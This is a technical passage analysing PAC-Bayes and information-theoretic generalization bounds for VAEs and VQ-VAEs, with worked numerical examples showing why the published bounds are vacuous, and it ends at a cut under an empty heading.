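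Two images in the format of MNIST, with 784 pixels and values between 0 and 1, are at most √784 = 28 apart, so Δ = 28. Suppose that 10,000 held-out images have an average KL of 25 nats and a typical error of 0.1 per pixel, which is a distance of 2.8. If both Lipschitz constants are 1, which is a generous assumption, and δ = 0.05, the best λ is 5,051.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 0.1 × 28 | 2.8 |
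| Sum of KLs over λ | 10,000 × 25 / 5,051 | 49.5 |
| Lipschitz term | 1 × 1 × 28 | 28.0 |
| Confidence term | ln 20 / 5,051 | 0.0006 |
| λΔ²/(8N) | 5,051 × 784 / 80,000 | 49.5 |
| Total | | 129.8 |

No error can exceed 28 as long as the decoder outputs pixel values between 0 and 1. The bound on the average error on new images is 129.8, almost five times as large, so it is vacuous. If both networks had Lipschitz constants of 5, the Lipschitz term alone would be 700.

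The same 10,000 images yield a far better guarantee without any KL divergence. If neither network has seen them, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, and the unseen loss is at most 2.8 + 28√(ln 20/20,000) = 3.1. Unlike this direct bound, the theorem still holds if someone trains the encoder, but not the decoder, on those images. But people rarely train VAEs that way, and Futami and Fujisawa (2025), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs*, call the assumption of an untrained decoder impractical.

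### Why the bound stays large

Three calculations suggest that neither a better model nor a larger dataset would fix the bound. Mbacke and colleagues do not make these calculations, but they follow from the paper's theorems in a few lines.

**The 2-nat limit.** The two terms that depend on λ and don't vanish with more data are NR/λ and λΔ²/(8N). Their product is RΔ²/8 whatever λ is, so shrinking one of them inflates the other. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and then it is

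Δ√(R/2)

For Δ = 28 and R = 25, this is 99. It doesn't depend on N, so a million held-out images would also give 99. R must be below 2 nats for the sum to be less than Δ, the largest possible error, even before adding the loss and the Lipschitz term. Since the rate is at least the mutual information, a code with a rate of 2 nats can reliably distinguish at most e² ≈ 7 equally common kinds of image. Even for the two-dimensional VAE that Hoffman and Johnson trained on MNIST, with a rate of 7.41 nats, the sum would be 54.

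N drops out because each example has its own code distribution. Catoni's bound uses all N examples to evaluate a single ρ, so chance errors average out. Here, each q(z|x) is evaluated on only one example, and every example adds a new KL divergence.

*Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* (Chen, Zhu and Shkurti, 2025) later derives the same quantity using information theory instead of PAC-Bayes, and needs no λ. Its bound contains √2 · s · √KL for each example, where s measures how widely the loss varies. If the loss stays within an interval of length Δ, then s is at most Δ/2, which gives Δ√(KL/2) plus a further contribution from the decoder.

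Mbacke and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that does not use the diameter. It assumes that the data come from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, passed through an unknown function with Lipschitz constant K₃. Nobody knows K₃ or d for real images. Under this assumption, the two terms add up to at least K₃√(2R), where R is the rate in nats, or 7.1K₃ at 25 nats. The mean distance between two images is at most K₃√(2d), so the KL part of the bound can be smaller than K₃√(2d) only if R is less than d.

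The paper states that its bounds on generated data, which contain the same KL terms, converge at a rate of N^(−1/2) when λ is about √N. With λ = √N, the last term is Δ²/(8√N), which shrinks at that rate. But the KL term is the sum of the KLs divided by √N, or R√N, which grows with N unless the sum stays bounded. In the example, the KL term is 2,500 for 10,000 images and 25,000 for a million.

For the sum to stay bounded as the number of images N grows, the average KL must fall like 1/N. A total of 25 nats over 10,000 images is 0.0025 nats per image, which is effectively posterior collapse. Even a code that only separates two equally common kinds of image needs ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per image, regardless of N.

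The paper adds that with λ ≈ N the bound converges faster, at a rate of N^(−1), but to a number larger than the training loss. That number includes R + Δ²/8, which is 123 in the example. Only the already negligible confidence term shrinks as N grows.

**The half-distance limit.** The Lipschitz term looks like something one could reduce by training smoother networks. However, a model that reconstructs well cannot be arbitrarily smooth. Take a training image and an unseen image, and go from one to the other by way of their reconstructions. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the images is at most the two reconstruction errors plus the distance between the reconstructions, which is on average at most K₁K₂ times the distance between the images. Averaging over all pairs gives

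(1 − K₁K₂) · d ≤ unseen loss + training loss

where d is the mean distance between training and unseen images. If both losses are a tenth of d, K₁K₂ must be at least 0.8. Perfect reconstruction requires K₁K₂ to be at least 1.

Now let B be the value of the bound in Theorem 4.2. If the bound is valid, the unseen loss is at most B. The training loss is at most B − K₁K₂d, because B contains both the training loss and the Lipschitz term, and its other terms are not negative. Substituting these into the inequality cancels K₁K₂d on both sides and leaves

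B ≥ d/2

So a valid bound is never below half the mean distance between training and unseen images, no matter how good the VAE is, how small its rate is or how much data there is. The bound in Theorem 4.3 is even larger.

The intermediate step of the proof, which bounds the average distance between unseen images and decoded training codes, gives an even stronger limit. Each decoded code is an image that doesn't depend on the unseen images, so this average can't be lower than the loss of the best constant output, the single image that minimizes the average loss. The final bound adds the Lipschitz term to the intermediate one. Whenever the intermediate inequality holds, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, the final bound is therefore at least as large as the loss of the best constant output, so it can never certify that a VAE reconstructs new images better than a model with no code.

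### The paper's experiments

Mbacke and colleagues computed the bound on two synthetic datasets of points in the plane. One has two clusters centered at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other is a noisy circle of radius 1.5. They removed points more than four standard deviations out to keep the diameter finite, and used 50,000 points for training, 20,000 for computing the bound and 20,000 for testing. Both networks had three hidden layers of 100 units and a preset Lipschitz constant of 2. They trained a model for each of nine values of λ.

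These are some of the results for the two clusters, with β = N/λ. The Lipschitz term is 10.67 in every row.

| β | Test loss | Loss on the points used for the bound | KL term | λΔ²/(8N) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1107 | 0.1110 | 0.02 | 89.00 | 99.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.1425 | 0.1436 | 0.20 | 8.90 | 19.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.2120 | 0.2162 | 0.96 | 1.78 | 13.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.2718 | 0.2725 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 13.54 |
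| 1 | 0.3586 | 0.3596 | 1.86 | 0.89 | 13.78 |

The diameter implied by these figures is 2.67, so the best bound, 13.54, is about five times the largest possible error. Removing the Lipschitz term would leave 2.87, which is still vacuous because it exceeds the diameter. On the circle, the best bound is 19.69 and the diameter is 3.8. The paper notes that the Lipschitz term and λΔ²/(8N) dominate, and suggests looking for a tighter replacement for the Lipschitz term.

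The bound also ranks the models badly. The model with β = 0.01 has the lowest test loss and by far the highest bound. This is partly because each row uses the λ that matches the model's β, which the theorem does not require. With a λ near N, the first model would also get a bound of about 13.5.

Neither set of points was used in training, so the two columns of losses should agree for any model, overfitted or not. Their close agreement is therefore not evidence that the KL penalty prevents overfitting. The experiment also hardly varied the KL divergence. Dividing the KL term by β gives the average KL per point, which stays between 1.86 and 2.02 nats while β changes by a factor of 100. The preset Lipschitz constants may have kept it in this range.

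### Bounds on generated data

The paper also bounds the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of a VAE's outputs and the data distribution. This is the smallest average distance one has to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other.

Theorem 5.1 concerns regenerated data, which one gets by picking a training example at random, encoding it and decoding the code. The Wasserstein distance between the data distribution and the regenerated distribution is at most

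training loss + (sum of KLs + ln(1/δ))/λ + λΔ²/(8N)

There is no Lipschitz term, because no unseen input passes through the encoder. Theorem 5.2 covers samples decoded from the prior. It adds the average over training examples of

K₂ √(‖μ‖² + ‖σ − 1‖²)

where the square root is a distance between q(z|x) and the prior. For a ten-dimensional code with μ = ±1 and σ = 0.1 in each dimension, it is √(10 + 8.1) = 4.25, and it vanishes only if the code has collapsed. Mbacke and colleagues take this extra term as a sign that good samples may require codes closer to the prior than the standard objective puts them. Chen and colleagues object that the term is unnecessary, and avoid it by bounding the error of generated samples directly.

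Minimizing the VAE objective minimizes only an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance to the data, although Mbacke and colleagues conclude that it minimizes the distance itself. The bound is a poor estimate of that distance. The 2-nat limit applies to it unchanged. The Wasserstein distance also matches each real image with a similar generated one, but the proof replaces it with the average distance between real and regenerated images paired at random. If a model regenerates the data distribution perfectly, the Wasserstein distance is zero, but the average distance between random pairs is as large as the distance between two unrelated real images.

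The limit from the best constant output therefore applies to both theorems. A generator that always produces the same well-chosen image has a Wasserstein distance equal to the loss of that constant output, and neither theorem can be used to prove that a VAE does better. Chen and colleagues' bound has the same weakness because their generation error also compares a generated image with an unrelated real one.

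### An application to robots

The argument has nevertheless spread to applied work. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) use it in their review of how robots should collect data, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*. They consider conditional VAEs, in which the encoder and decoder both receive extra information. Here, the data are sensor measurements, and the extra information is the robot's state, such as the position of its camera. The decoder predicts what the sensor would measure in a given state.

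They give the bound schematically as the training loss plus the sum of KLs over λ plus a remainder that collects all other terms. They conclude that the KL penalty controls a quantity that limits the loss on new data, and count this as an advantage of conditional VAEs for robots that learn while they explore. But the remainder contains the counterpart of λΔ²/(8N), so raising λ to shrink the KL term enlarges the remainder. If one fills in the missing terms from the proof by Mbacke and colleagues, the limit from the best constant output applies in a modified form. The decoder can still use the robot's state when the code is held fixed, so the bound cannot fall below the loss of the best prediction from the state alone, and therefore cannot show that the code improves on that prediction.

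Sun and colleagues do point out a different obstacle. The theorem assumes that examples are independent draws from one distribution, but a robot moves continuously, so its successive measurements resemble each other. They propose steering the robot so that, over a long run, the time it spends in each region matches a chosen distribution. Averages along its path then converge to the corresponding expected values, which justifies treating the training loss as an estimate of the expected loss in the long run. However, this does not bound the error after a finite number of measurements, as a generalization bound would.

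The review also describes hardware experiments by Pinosky and Murphey (2024), in which robots trained conditional VAEs from scratch in about 15 minutes. The models identified more than 75% of the objects in new environments. When the robots moved at random instead, the codes collapsed in two of five trials. These experiments measured performance on new data directly. They compared ways of collecting data under the same kind of training objective, so the improvement is due to the data, not the KL penalty.

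## Allowing for a decoder trained on the same data

The PAC-Bayes bound on codes treats each code as a predictor. If a code is chosen before seeing the data, its training loss is an average of N independent quantities, so by Hoeffding's inequality it is probably close to the loss on unseen data. But a code's prediction is the image that the decoder produces from it. If the decoder was trained on the same images, every code's prediction depends on them, even for codes that the encoder never produces. Fixing the prior in advance then no longer helps, because training changes the image that each code decodes to.

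Ordinary VAE training fits the encoder and decoder to the same images in one run, so the rate can be zero even when the decoder has memorized all of them.

### Two ways to memorize a training set

Take 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, and suppose the decoder can represent any distribution.

A *peaked decoder* has the same output distribution for every code z. This distribution is a mixture of 60,000 Gaussians, one centered on each training image, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel. The encoder outputs the prior for every input, so the rate is zero.

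A *lookup decoder* divides the code space into 60,000 regions, one per training image, that each hold an equal share of the prior's mass. It maps every code in region i to a single narrow Gaussian centered on image i. The encoder maps image i to the prior restricted to region i, so the KL term for each image is ln 60,000 = 11.0 nats.

Such a Gaussian has a negative log-density of 392 ln(2π × 0.0001) = −2,890 nats at its center. The peaked decoder gives each peak 1/60,000 of the probability, which adds 11 nats to its distortion. If a new image differs from the nearest training image by 0.1 per pixel, the squared distance is 7.84, which adds 7.84/0.0002 = 39,200 nats to the loss.

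| Decoder | Training distortion | Rate | Training loss | Loss on the new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | −2,879 | 0 | −2,879 | about 36,300 |
| Lookup | −2,890 | 11 | −2,879 | about 36,300 |

For comparison, a model that always outputs the same image, with a typical error and a standard deviation both equal to 0.3 per pixel, has a loss of about 169 nats on any image. Both memorizing decoders have losses thousands of nats lower than this on the training set, but tens of thousands of nats higher on new data.

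The lookup decoder and the peaked decoder have equal training losses, and so do decoders in between. A decoder with L regions that each store 60,000/L images has a rate of ln L, and its distortion offsets the change in rate. So the rate of a VAE that has memorized its training set can lie anywhere between 0 and 11 nats. A larger β doesn't prevent memorization either. It favors the peaked decoder over the lookup decoder, and the peaked decoder has zero KL, so β doesn't penalize it.

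The peaked decoder also violates the bound. If an image's loss is 0 when its negative log-likelihood is below zero and 1 otherwise, Catoni's bound applies without any Lipschitz term, because every input has the same code distribution. For δ = 0.05, it would limit the loss on unseen images to √(ln 20/120,000) = 0.005, but the true value is close to 1. The proof requires the average of e^(λG) over possible training sets to be at most 20 at the best λ, which is 1,199. But the gap G is about 1 for every code and every training set, so the average is about e^1,199.

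A standard decoder treats the pixels as independent given the code, so it can't produce a mixture of whole images and therefore can't be a peaked decoder. A decoder that predicts each pixel from the previous ones can be one. A standard decoder with enough weights can be a lookup decoder, although a Gaussian encoder can't match the regions exactly and would need more than 11 nats. In *On PAC-Bayesian reconstruction guarantees for VAEs*, Chérief-Abdellatif, Shi and colleagues (2022) write that it is widely acknowledged that a VAE with infinite capacity memorizes the training data and interpolates between the memorized points.

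The lookup decoder does less badly at reconstruction than at likelihood. It returns the nearest training image, which is at a distance of 2.8 and may look acceptable if the training set is dense.

### Using images that neither network has seen

The simplest remedy is to compute the bound on images that were not used to train either network, as Mbacke and colleagues recommend. They point out that a common PAC-Bayes shortcut does not work here. The shortcut is to choose the prior with part of the data, train on all of it, and compute the bound on the data not used to choose the prior. This is valid when only the prior has to be independent of that remaining data. Here the decoder has to be independent of it too, and it is not when both networks are trained jointly on all the data.

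Testing on held-out images immediately identifies both memorizing decoders. If 100 held-out images all have a loss of 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality we can be 95% confident that at least 88% of unseen images also have a loss of 1.

Unlike a test-set average, the theory also bounds the Wasserstein distance and allows the encoder to keep training on the held-out images. A test-set estimate would need a correction for that training, such as ln M for a list of M encoders. But the theory's bounds can't show that a VAE does better than the best constant output, so the plain test-set estimate is more useful in practice.

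### Putting the KL on the weights

One can get a guarantee from the training images by treating the encoder and decoder together as the predictor. The prior is then a distribution over their weights, chosen in advance, and the KL divergence measures how far training has moved the weights from this prior. Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues do this for reconstruction.

For black-and-white images, their loss is the average of −ln p(x|z) over codes from the encoder. This loss has no maximum, because a decoder can assign a probability near zero to a pixel's true color, so they keep each predicted probability between 0.005 and 0.995 and rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. With 784 pixels, the loss before rescaling ranges from 3.9 to 4,154 nats. If the rescaling uses the whole range, a difference of 0.01 on the new scale equals about 42 nats.

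Give a network with P weights a Gaussian prior with mean w₀ and standard deviation τ. After training, draw its weights from a Gaussian with mean w and standard deviation t. The KL divergence between the two is

KL = ½ [‖w − w₀‖²/τ² + P(t²/τ² − 1 − ln(t²/τ²))]

This is the formula for the rate with weights in place of codes. The bound then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

unseen loss ≤ training loss + √((KL of encoder weights + c)/(2N)) + √((KL of decoder weights + c)/(2N))

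where c = ln(2√N/δ), and both losses are averages over the random weights. The bound holds for all values of w and t at once, so training can minimize the right-hand side directly. The VAE's rate does not appear in it, and neither does the prior p(z).

This KL is large for the memorizing decoders. With the 0-or-1 loss used earlier, their training loss is 0 and their loss on unseen images is about 1. The corresponding bound for a single KL over all the weights can then hold only if that KL is at least about 2N, or 120,000 nats for 60,000 images. So although the peaked decoder has a rate of zero, the KL over its weights is at least about 2 nats per training image under any prior fixed in advance, except on the small share of training sets for which the bound may fail.

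For the final certificate, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues use a tighter bound, which holds for one random draw of the weights instead of an average. Let r̂ be the training loss and r the unseen loss, both between 0 and 1. Then

r̂ ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂) ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)) ≤ (A + c)/N

The quantity A is (‖w − w₀ + ε‖² − ‖ε‖²)/(2τ²), summed over both networks, where ε is the noise added to the weights, with standard deviation τ. On average over the noise, it equals ‖w − w₀‖²/(2τ²). One solves the inequality numerically for the largest possible r. (The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, but the standard inequality has the training loss first.)

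The networks in the paper have three layers each, with 400 units per hidden layer and a 50-dimensional code, for a total of about one million weights on MNIST. The best τ was usually 0.01. With N = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and a rescaled training loss of 0.018, or about 79 nats, the certificate depends on how far the weights move:

| Typical movement per weight | A | Limit on the unseen loss |
|---|---|---|
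| 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.00026 | 332 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | about 505,000 | 0.9998 |

The limit is only 10 nats above the training loss if the weights don't move, but it is vacuous if each weight moves by one prior standard deviation. So how useful the limit is depends almost entirely on choosing a good w₀.

Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues tried setting w₀ to zero, drawing it at random, and taking it from a β-VAE trained beforehand, with or without dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They used MNIST and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with 24,345 training images. They trained each model for about 500,000 steps, including any steps used to train w₀.

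The certificates were vacuous for ordinary β-VAEs but not for models trained on the PAC-Bayes objective. These models matched the test reconstruction of the best β-VAE (β = 0.1) and had much smaller generalization gaps. However, when w₀ came from a β-VAE with a large β, reconstruction was very bad and the gap almost vanished, which suggests that the small gap came from underfitting.

The tight certificates are less impressive than they seem, because they are for models whose w₀ came from a β-VAE trained with dropout, so most of the learning happened before the theorem was applied. When the prior is learned from data, the certificate must use images that were not used to train w₀, and N counts only those images. If the weights then hardly move from w₀, the certificate is roughly a held-out estimate for that β-VAE.

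Reducing the weight penalty by a factor of 10,000 during training let the networks move further. Test reconstruction improved considerably and the gaps stayed small, but the certificates became vacuous, so the theorem can't explain why these models generalized.

One of these variants combined w₀ = 0 with dropout and the reduced weight penalty, and both its test reconstruction and its gap were very competitive on both datasets. Neither the objective nor w₀ involved a KL divergence on codes, so that penalty isn't necessary for a small reconstruction gap. The experiment doesn't establish what kept the gap small without it, because dropout, noise in the weights and the remaining weight penalty all changed together. The paper concludes that the codes' KL is not a particularly relevant measure of generalization for reconstruction, and suggests learning p(z) after the networks to improve sampling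 without affecting reconstruction.

### Adding a term for the decoder

Chen and colleagues keep the KL of the codes and add a second quantity for what the decoder has learned. (Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for VAEs*, instead derive a bound that has no decoder term at all.)

They compare two errors. The training reconstruction error compares each training image with its own reconstruction. The *generation error* decodes a code drawn from the prior and compares the result with an independent real image. Their generalization gap is the generation error minus the training reconstruction error, averaged over training sets. Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that its absolute value is at most

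(√2 · s/N) Σ √(KLᵢ + I(X̂ᵢ; Xᵢ | Zᵢ))

The sum runs over the N training images. KLᵢ is the KL divergence from the code distribution of image i to the prior, averaged over training sets, and s measures how widely the loss varies. The new quantity, the conditional mutual information I(X̂ᵢ; Xᵢ | Zᵢ), measures how much the decoder's output X̂ᵢ reveals about the training image Xᵢ once the code Zᵢ is known. It is zero for a decoder fixed in advance, because the output then depends on the training image only through the code.

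This quantity is large when the decoder memorizes. In the lookup decoder, the code is only an index and the output is the image itself, so the conditional mutual information is very large. The peaked decoder matters for the log-likelihood loss, for which Chen and colleagues define X̂ as the decoder's whole output distribution. All the training images can be recovered from that distribution, so for continuous data the information is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, as it should for a decoder that has memorized its training set.

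However, the theorem is false as stated. Suppose there are two equally common images, a and b, and the training set contains one of them. There are two codes, equally likely under the prior, and the encoder assigns one to a and the other to b. The decoder maps the training image's code to that image and the other code to a third image, c. Any two of the three images are a distance of 1 apart.

The training reconstruction error is 0. A random code yields the training image half the time, and a new image then matches it half the time, so the generation error and the gap are both 0.75. The KL is ln 2, and the conditional mutual information is 0 because the code already identifies the image. Distances lie between 0 and 1, so s is at most ½, and the theorem would limit the gap to √2 × ½ × √(ln 2) = 0.59, below the actual 0.75.

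The last step of the proof is wrong. It should compare the decoder's output for a code with the average output for that code over *all* training sets. The conditional mutual information compares it only with the average over training sets in which image i received that code. Replacing this term with the average KL divergence to the average output over all training sets repairs the theorem. In the example, this adds another ln 2 under the square root and raises the limit to 0.83.

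For VAEs, Chen and colleagues bound the expected Wasserstein distance between real and generated data (Theorem 5.1). This bound is the training reconstruction error plus the expression from Theorem 4.1, so it needs the same repair.

### Estimating the decoder term

Computing the conditional mutual information exactly would require training on many datasets. Chen and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only one. They decode the training codes with both the trained decoder and an untrained copy with random weights, then average the KL divergence from the trained decoder's output to the untrained decoder's output. Dividing this average by N gives their upper limit on the average conditional mutual information. They suggest using this limit as an additional penalty in training.

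For a black-and-white image, an untrained decoder outputs probabilities near 0.5. A trained decoder that is confident about every pixel differs from it by about ln 2 = 0.69 nats per pixel, or 710 nats for the 1,024 pixels used in the paper's experiments. Dividing by 60,000 gives 0.012 nats, which is negligible next to a rate of 25 nats.

Dividing by N is not justified in general, because it assumes that every training image influences X̂ᵢ equally. X̂ᵢ is the reconstruction of image i, so image i may influence it far more than the others do. In the lookup decoder, image i has all the influence, and dividing by N makes the estimate too small by a factor of N. Without the division, the comparison with an untrained decoder gives a valid limit on the conditional mutual information, but that limit is 710 nats, which makes the bound vacuous.

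Using the estimate as a training penalty also pulls the decoder's outputs toward those of a random network, which conflicts with sharp reconstruction whether or not the decoder has memorized anything.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report an experiment with a VAE trained on MNIST for 100 epochs. They computed both their own bound and that of Mbacke and colleagues from the training data. Their own bound followed the test loss closely, but the Mbacke bound fell below it, which they attribute to the decoder having learned from the same data. However, the test loss here is the VAE loss, while the theorems bound a Wasserstein distance, so this result doesn't strictly show that the Mbacke bound was violated.

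They also compared the estimated decoder term with a memorization score by Van den Burg and Williams, which measures how much more likely an image becomes when the training set includes it. The two rose similarly during training. This is weak evidence that the estimate detects memorization, because a decoder that learns general features also moves away from its random copy during training.

### What the generation error measures

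Even with a perfect estimate of the decoder term, the bound could not show that the samples are good, because the generation error compares real images with unrelated generated ones. For a perfect generator, this error equals the mean distance between two random real images, so any valid upper bound on it must be at least that large, even though the Wasserstein distance is zero.

The two clusters from the experiments by Mbacke and colleagues, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), make this concrete:

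| Generator | Wasserstein distance to the data | Generation error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1.09 |
| Always outputs (0, 0) | 1.005 | 1.005 |

The generator that always outputs the origin has the lower generation error, even though there are no data there. No generator can have a lower generation error than the best constant output, so minimizing this error would encourage a generator to produce a single typical image.

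The log-likelihood version has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues use it to limit the KL divergence from the data distribution to the generated distribution. The likelihood of an image is an average of p(x|z) over codes from the prior, but the generation error averages −ln p(x|z), so it heavily penalizes every code that doesn't fit the image.

Take a one-dimensional VAE with a standard Gaussian prior and a decoder that outputs a Gaussian with mean z and variance v. If the data have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 + v, the generator is perfect and the true KL divergence is zero. The generation error minus the entropy of the data, which is the quantity that the theorem limits, is

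1/v − ½ ln(1 + 1/v)

This is 0.65 nats for v = 1 and 97.7 nats for v = 0.01. The guaranteed slack grows as the code determines the output more precisely. For a perfect generator, this slack is zero only if the decoder ignores the code.

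## Bounds that compare training codes with test codes

So far, the bounds for jointly trained networks include a term for the decoder, either for its weights or for the information its outputs contain about the training images. Another approach leaves the decoder out and compares only the codes. A classifier that works on codes has no other access to the image, so if it does better on training images than on new images with the same label, the codes of the two groups must differ. Comparing the codes is therefore enough to bound this difference in performance, however large the classifier is. This works for classification, but the reconstruction loss compares the output with the image itself, and the bounds that extend the idea to VAEs are vacuous or, in one case, false.

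### Ghost samples

In the proof, we draw 2N examples in N pairs and flip a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The other N examples form the ghost sample, which is not used in training and does not have to be collected in practice. On average, the loss on the ghost sample equals the loss on unseen data. If there is a generalization gap, the losses on the two halves therefore differ and carry information about the coin flips.

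Futami and Fujisawa quote a bound of this kind by Hellström and Durisi. Let C be the largest possible loss and I the mutual information between the coin flips and the losses on all 2N examples, once the examples are known. Then

average gap ≤ C√(2I/N)

Each coin flip contains ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so the bound is at most 1.18C. The bound reaches this value when the decoder has memorized its training set, because a low loss then identifies every training image.

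The losses depend on both the decoder and the codes. To get a bound that depends only on the codes, one can use the change of measure from PAC-Bayes theory with a *symmetric prior*, which may depend on all 2N examples but not on which half was the training set.

*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2023) shows the benefit with classifiers that answer "yes" to every number above some threshold. For N = 1,000, the 2,000 examples allow only 2,001 patterns of answers. If the prior gives each pattern equal weight, the KL is ln 2,001 = 7.6 nats, and the paper's bound for predictions, √(2·KL/N), is 0.12. If the prior is fixed in advance and treats every answer as an independent coin flip, the KL is 2,000 × 0.69 = 1,386 nats. The bound is then 1.67, although the error rate cannot exceed 1. More data does not lower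 this bound, because each new example adds another 0.69 nats to the KL.

### Classifiers with a trained decoder

Because the encoder and decoder are trained together, swapping examples between the training and test halves would change the training set and thus the decoder. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore leave the examples in place and swap only their codes. Their prior over the 2N codes must stay the same when the codes of any two examples with the same label are swapped.

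The proof first replaces the actual codes with codes drawn from this prior, at the cost of a KL divergence. Under the prior, training and ghost examples with the same label have interchangeable codes, so any decoder makes equally many errors on both, apart from chance. The two halves may also contain slightly different numbers of each label, which adds the number of classes to the bound:

average gap ≤ 2√((2·KL + number of classes + 2)/N) + ε

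The KL covers all 2N codes jointly. The ε lets one compute the KL for a coarser encoder instead, if switching encoders changes the gap by at most ε. Without this option, a deterministic encoder with continuous codes could have an infinite KL.

For a deterministic encoder with finitely many codes, the smallest possible KL is the log of the number of distinct ways to rearrange the codes within each class. If all images of a class share one code, there is only one arrangement, so the KL is zero. With ten classes and 50,000 training images, the bound is then 0.031. But if every class is split evenly between two codes, the KL is about 1.39 nats per training image and the bound is 3.3, unless merging the two codes hardly changes the gap. The theorem therefore gives smaller bounds for encoders that discard differences within a class. For the bound to be below 1 in this example, the KL must be below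 0.062 nats per code.

*Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2025) proves a bound without the square root. It applies to a measure of the difference between the training and ghost error rates. This measure is at least the squared difference between the two rates and, if the training error is zero, at least the ghost error itself. It is at most (KL + ln N)/N plus a correction for differing label frequencies. For 50,000 images, ten classes, no training errors and a total KL of 500 nats, the older bound is 0.28 and the new one is about 0.04.

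When the difference in error rates is no larger than the difference in label frequencies, the correction equals the left side of the inequality, so the inequality holds trivially. The bound therefore cannot guarantee a gap below about √(number of classes/N), or 0.014 here.

### A mixture prior as a regularizer

The 2025 paper also turns the KL into a training penalty. Each class y gets its own prior, a mixture of Gaussians with weights α, and the penalty for an image x with label y is

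−ln Σ α · exp(−KL(q(z|x) ‖ component))

where the sum runs over the components of class y. If there is just one component, a standard Gaussian, this is the KL term of the VAE.

For each mini-batch during training, the algorithm calculates how much each component contributes to explaining each code, giving closer components more weight. It then moves each component's mean, variance and weight a small step toward the weighted averages of the codes that component explains, and adds a little noise.

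In the earlier one-dimensional example, a code with μ = ±1 and σ = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.31 nats from a standard Gaussian prior. If the prior is instead an equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same σ, centered at +1 and −1, the KL divergence falls to ln 2 = 0.69 nats, which is the information about which center the code belongs to. If the label determines the center, the prior for each class needs only one component, and the KL divergence is zero.

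Sefidgaran and colleagues trained image classifiers without a penalty and with three kinds of penalty, five times each. The fixed-prior column shows results for the variational information bottleneck, which applies the VAE's KL penalty to a classifier. The class-dependent Gaussians come from their 2023 paper. The numbers are test accuracies in percent.

| Encoder | Dataset | No penalty | Fixed Gaussian | Class-dependent Gaussians | Gaussian mixture |
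|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Small convolutional network | USPS | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
| Small convolutional network | INTEL | 75.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 49.7 |

The fixed prior gains 0.3 to 1.4 points over no penalty, and the mixture gains 1.5 to 6.9. This is decent evidence that the choice of prior matters more than having a KL penalty at all. However, the table gives the best test accuracy over several penalty weights, which inflates the results of every method that has a weight to tune. The mixture also uses labels, which an ordinary VAE doesn't have, to pull images of the same class together.

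The theorem doesn't guarantee generalization for these models either. Its KL term includes both training and ghost codes, but training can penalize only the training codes. The moving components also only partly satisfy the symmetry condition, although the paper shows that a slightly asymmetric prior adds only a small term to the bound.

### From labels to reconstruction

A vector-quantized VAE (VQ-VAE) has a codebook of K vectors, and its encoder picks one of them for each image. The original design picks the vector nearest to the encoder's output, while some later versions pick at random, with nearer vectors more likely. Futami and Fujisawa adapt the ghost-sample argument to the squared reconstruction error of VQ-VAEs.

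Pair each training image with a new image. The gap between test loss and training loss is the sum of two differences:

- *code swap:* error between the new image and its own decoded code, minus error between the new image and the decoded training code
- *image swap:* error between the new image and the decoded training code, minus error between the training image and the decoded training code

For the code swap, the proof uses a symmetric prior that does not depend on which code of a pair belongs to which image. For the image swap, it expands the squares. The squared lengths of the two images cancel on average, leaving the difference between the images multiplied by the decoder's output. This product would average nearly zero if the codes came from a prior that does not depend on the images. No step requires similar images to have similar codes, so the proof avoids the Lipschitz constants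 that Mbacke and colleagues needed.

The result is Theorem 2 of the paper:

average gap ≤ 2C√((KL_fixed + KL_swap)/N) + C/√N

KL_fixed is N times the rate, computed with a prior over the codebook instead of the Gaussian. KL_swap measures how much the codes reveal about the order within each pair. The decoder does not appear in the bound, even though it was trained on the same images.

With a codebook of 128 vectors, a uniform prior and an encoder that always picks the nearest vector, KL_fixed is ln 128 = 4.85 nats per image. This term alone makes the bound 2√4.85 = 4.4 times the largest possible loss, C. KL_swap adds ln 2 for every pair whose images have different codes, which raises the bound to 4.7C if the encoder uses all codes equally. Neither term shrinks with more data. The bound is below C only if the two terms total less than 0.25 nats per image.

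A smaller codebook or a better prior wouldn't solve the problem. In a working autoencoder, the image swap is large and positive, because a decoded 3 looks much more like the training image it came from than like a new 7. The code swap is large and negative for the same reason. The two nearly cancel, but the proof bounds each separately, so the bound is at least as large as the image swap. Adding the training loss to the image swap gives the average error between new images and decoded training codes. As with the bound by Mbacke and colleagues, this error can't be lower than the loss of the best constant output. Theorem 2 therefore never shows that a VQ-VAE reconstructs new images better than a model with no code.

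### What a better prior can remove

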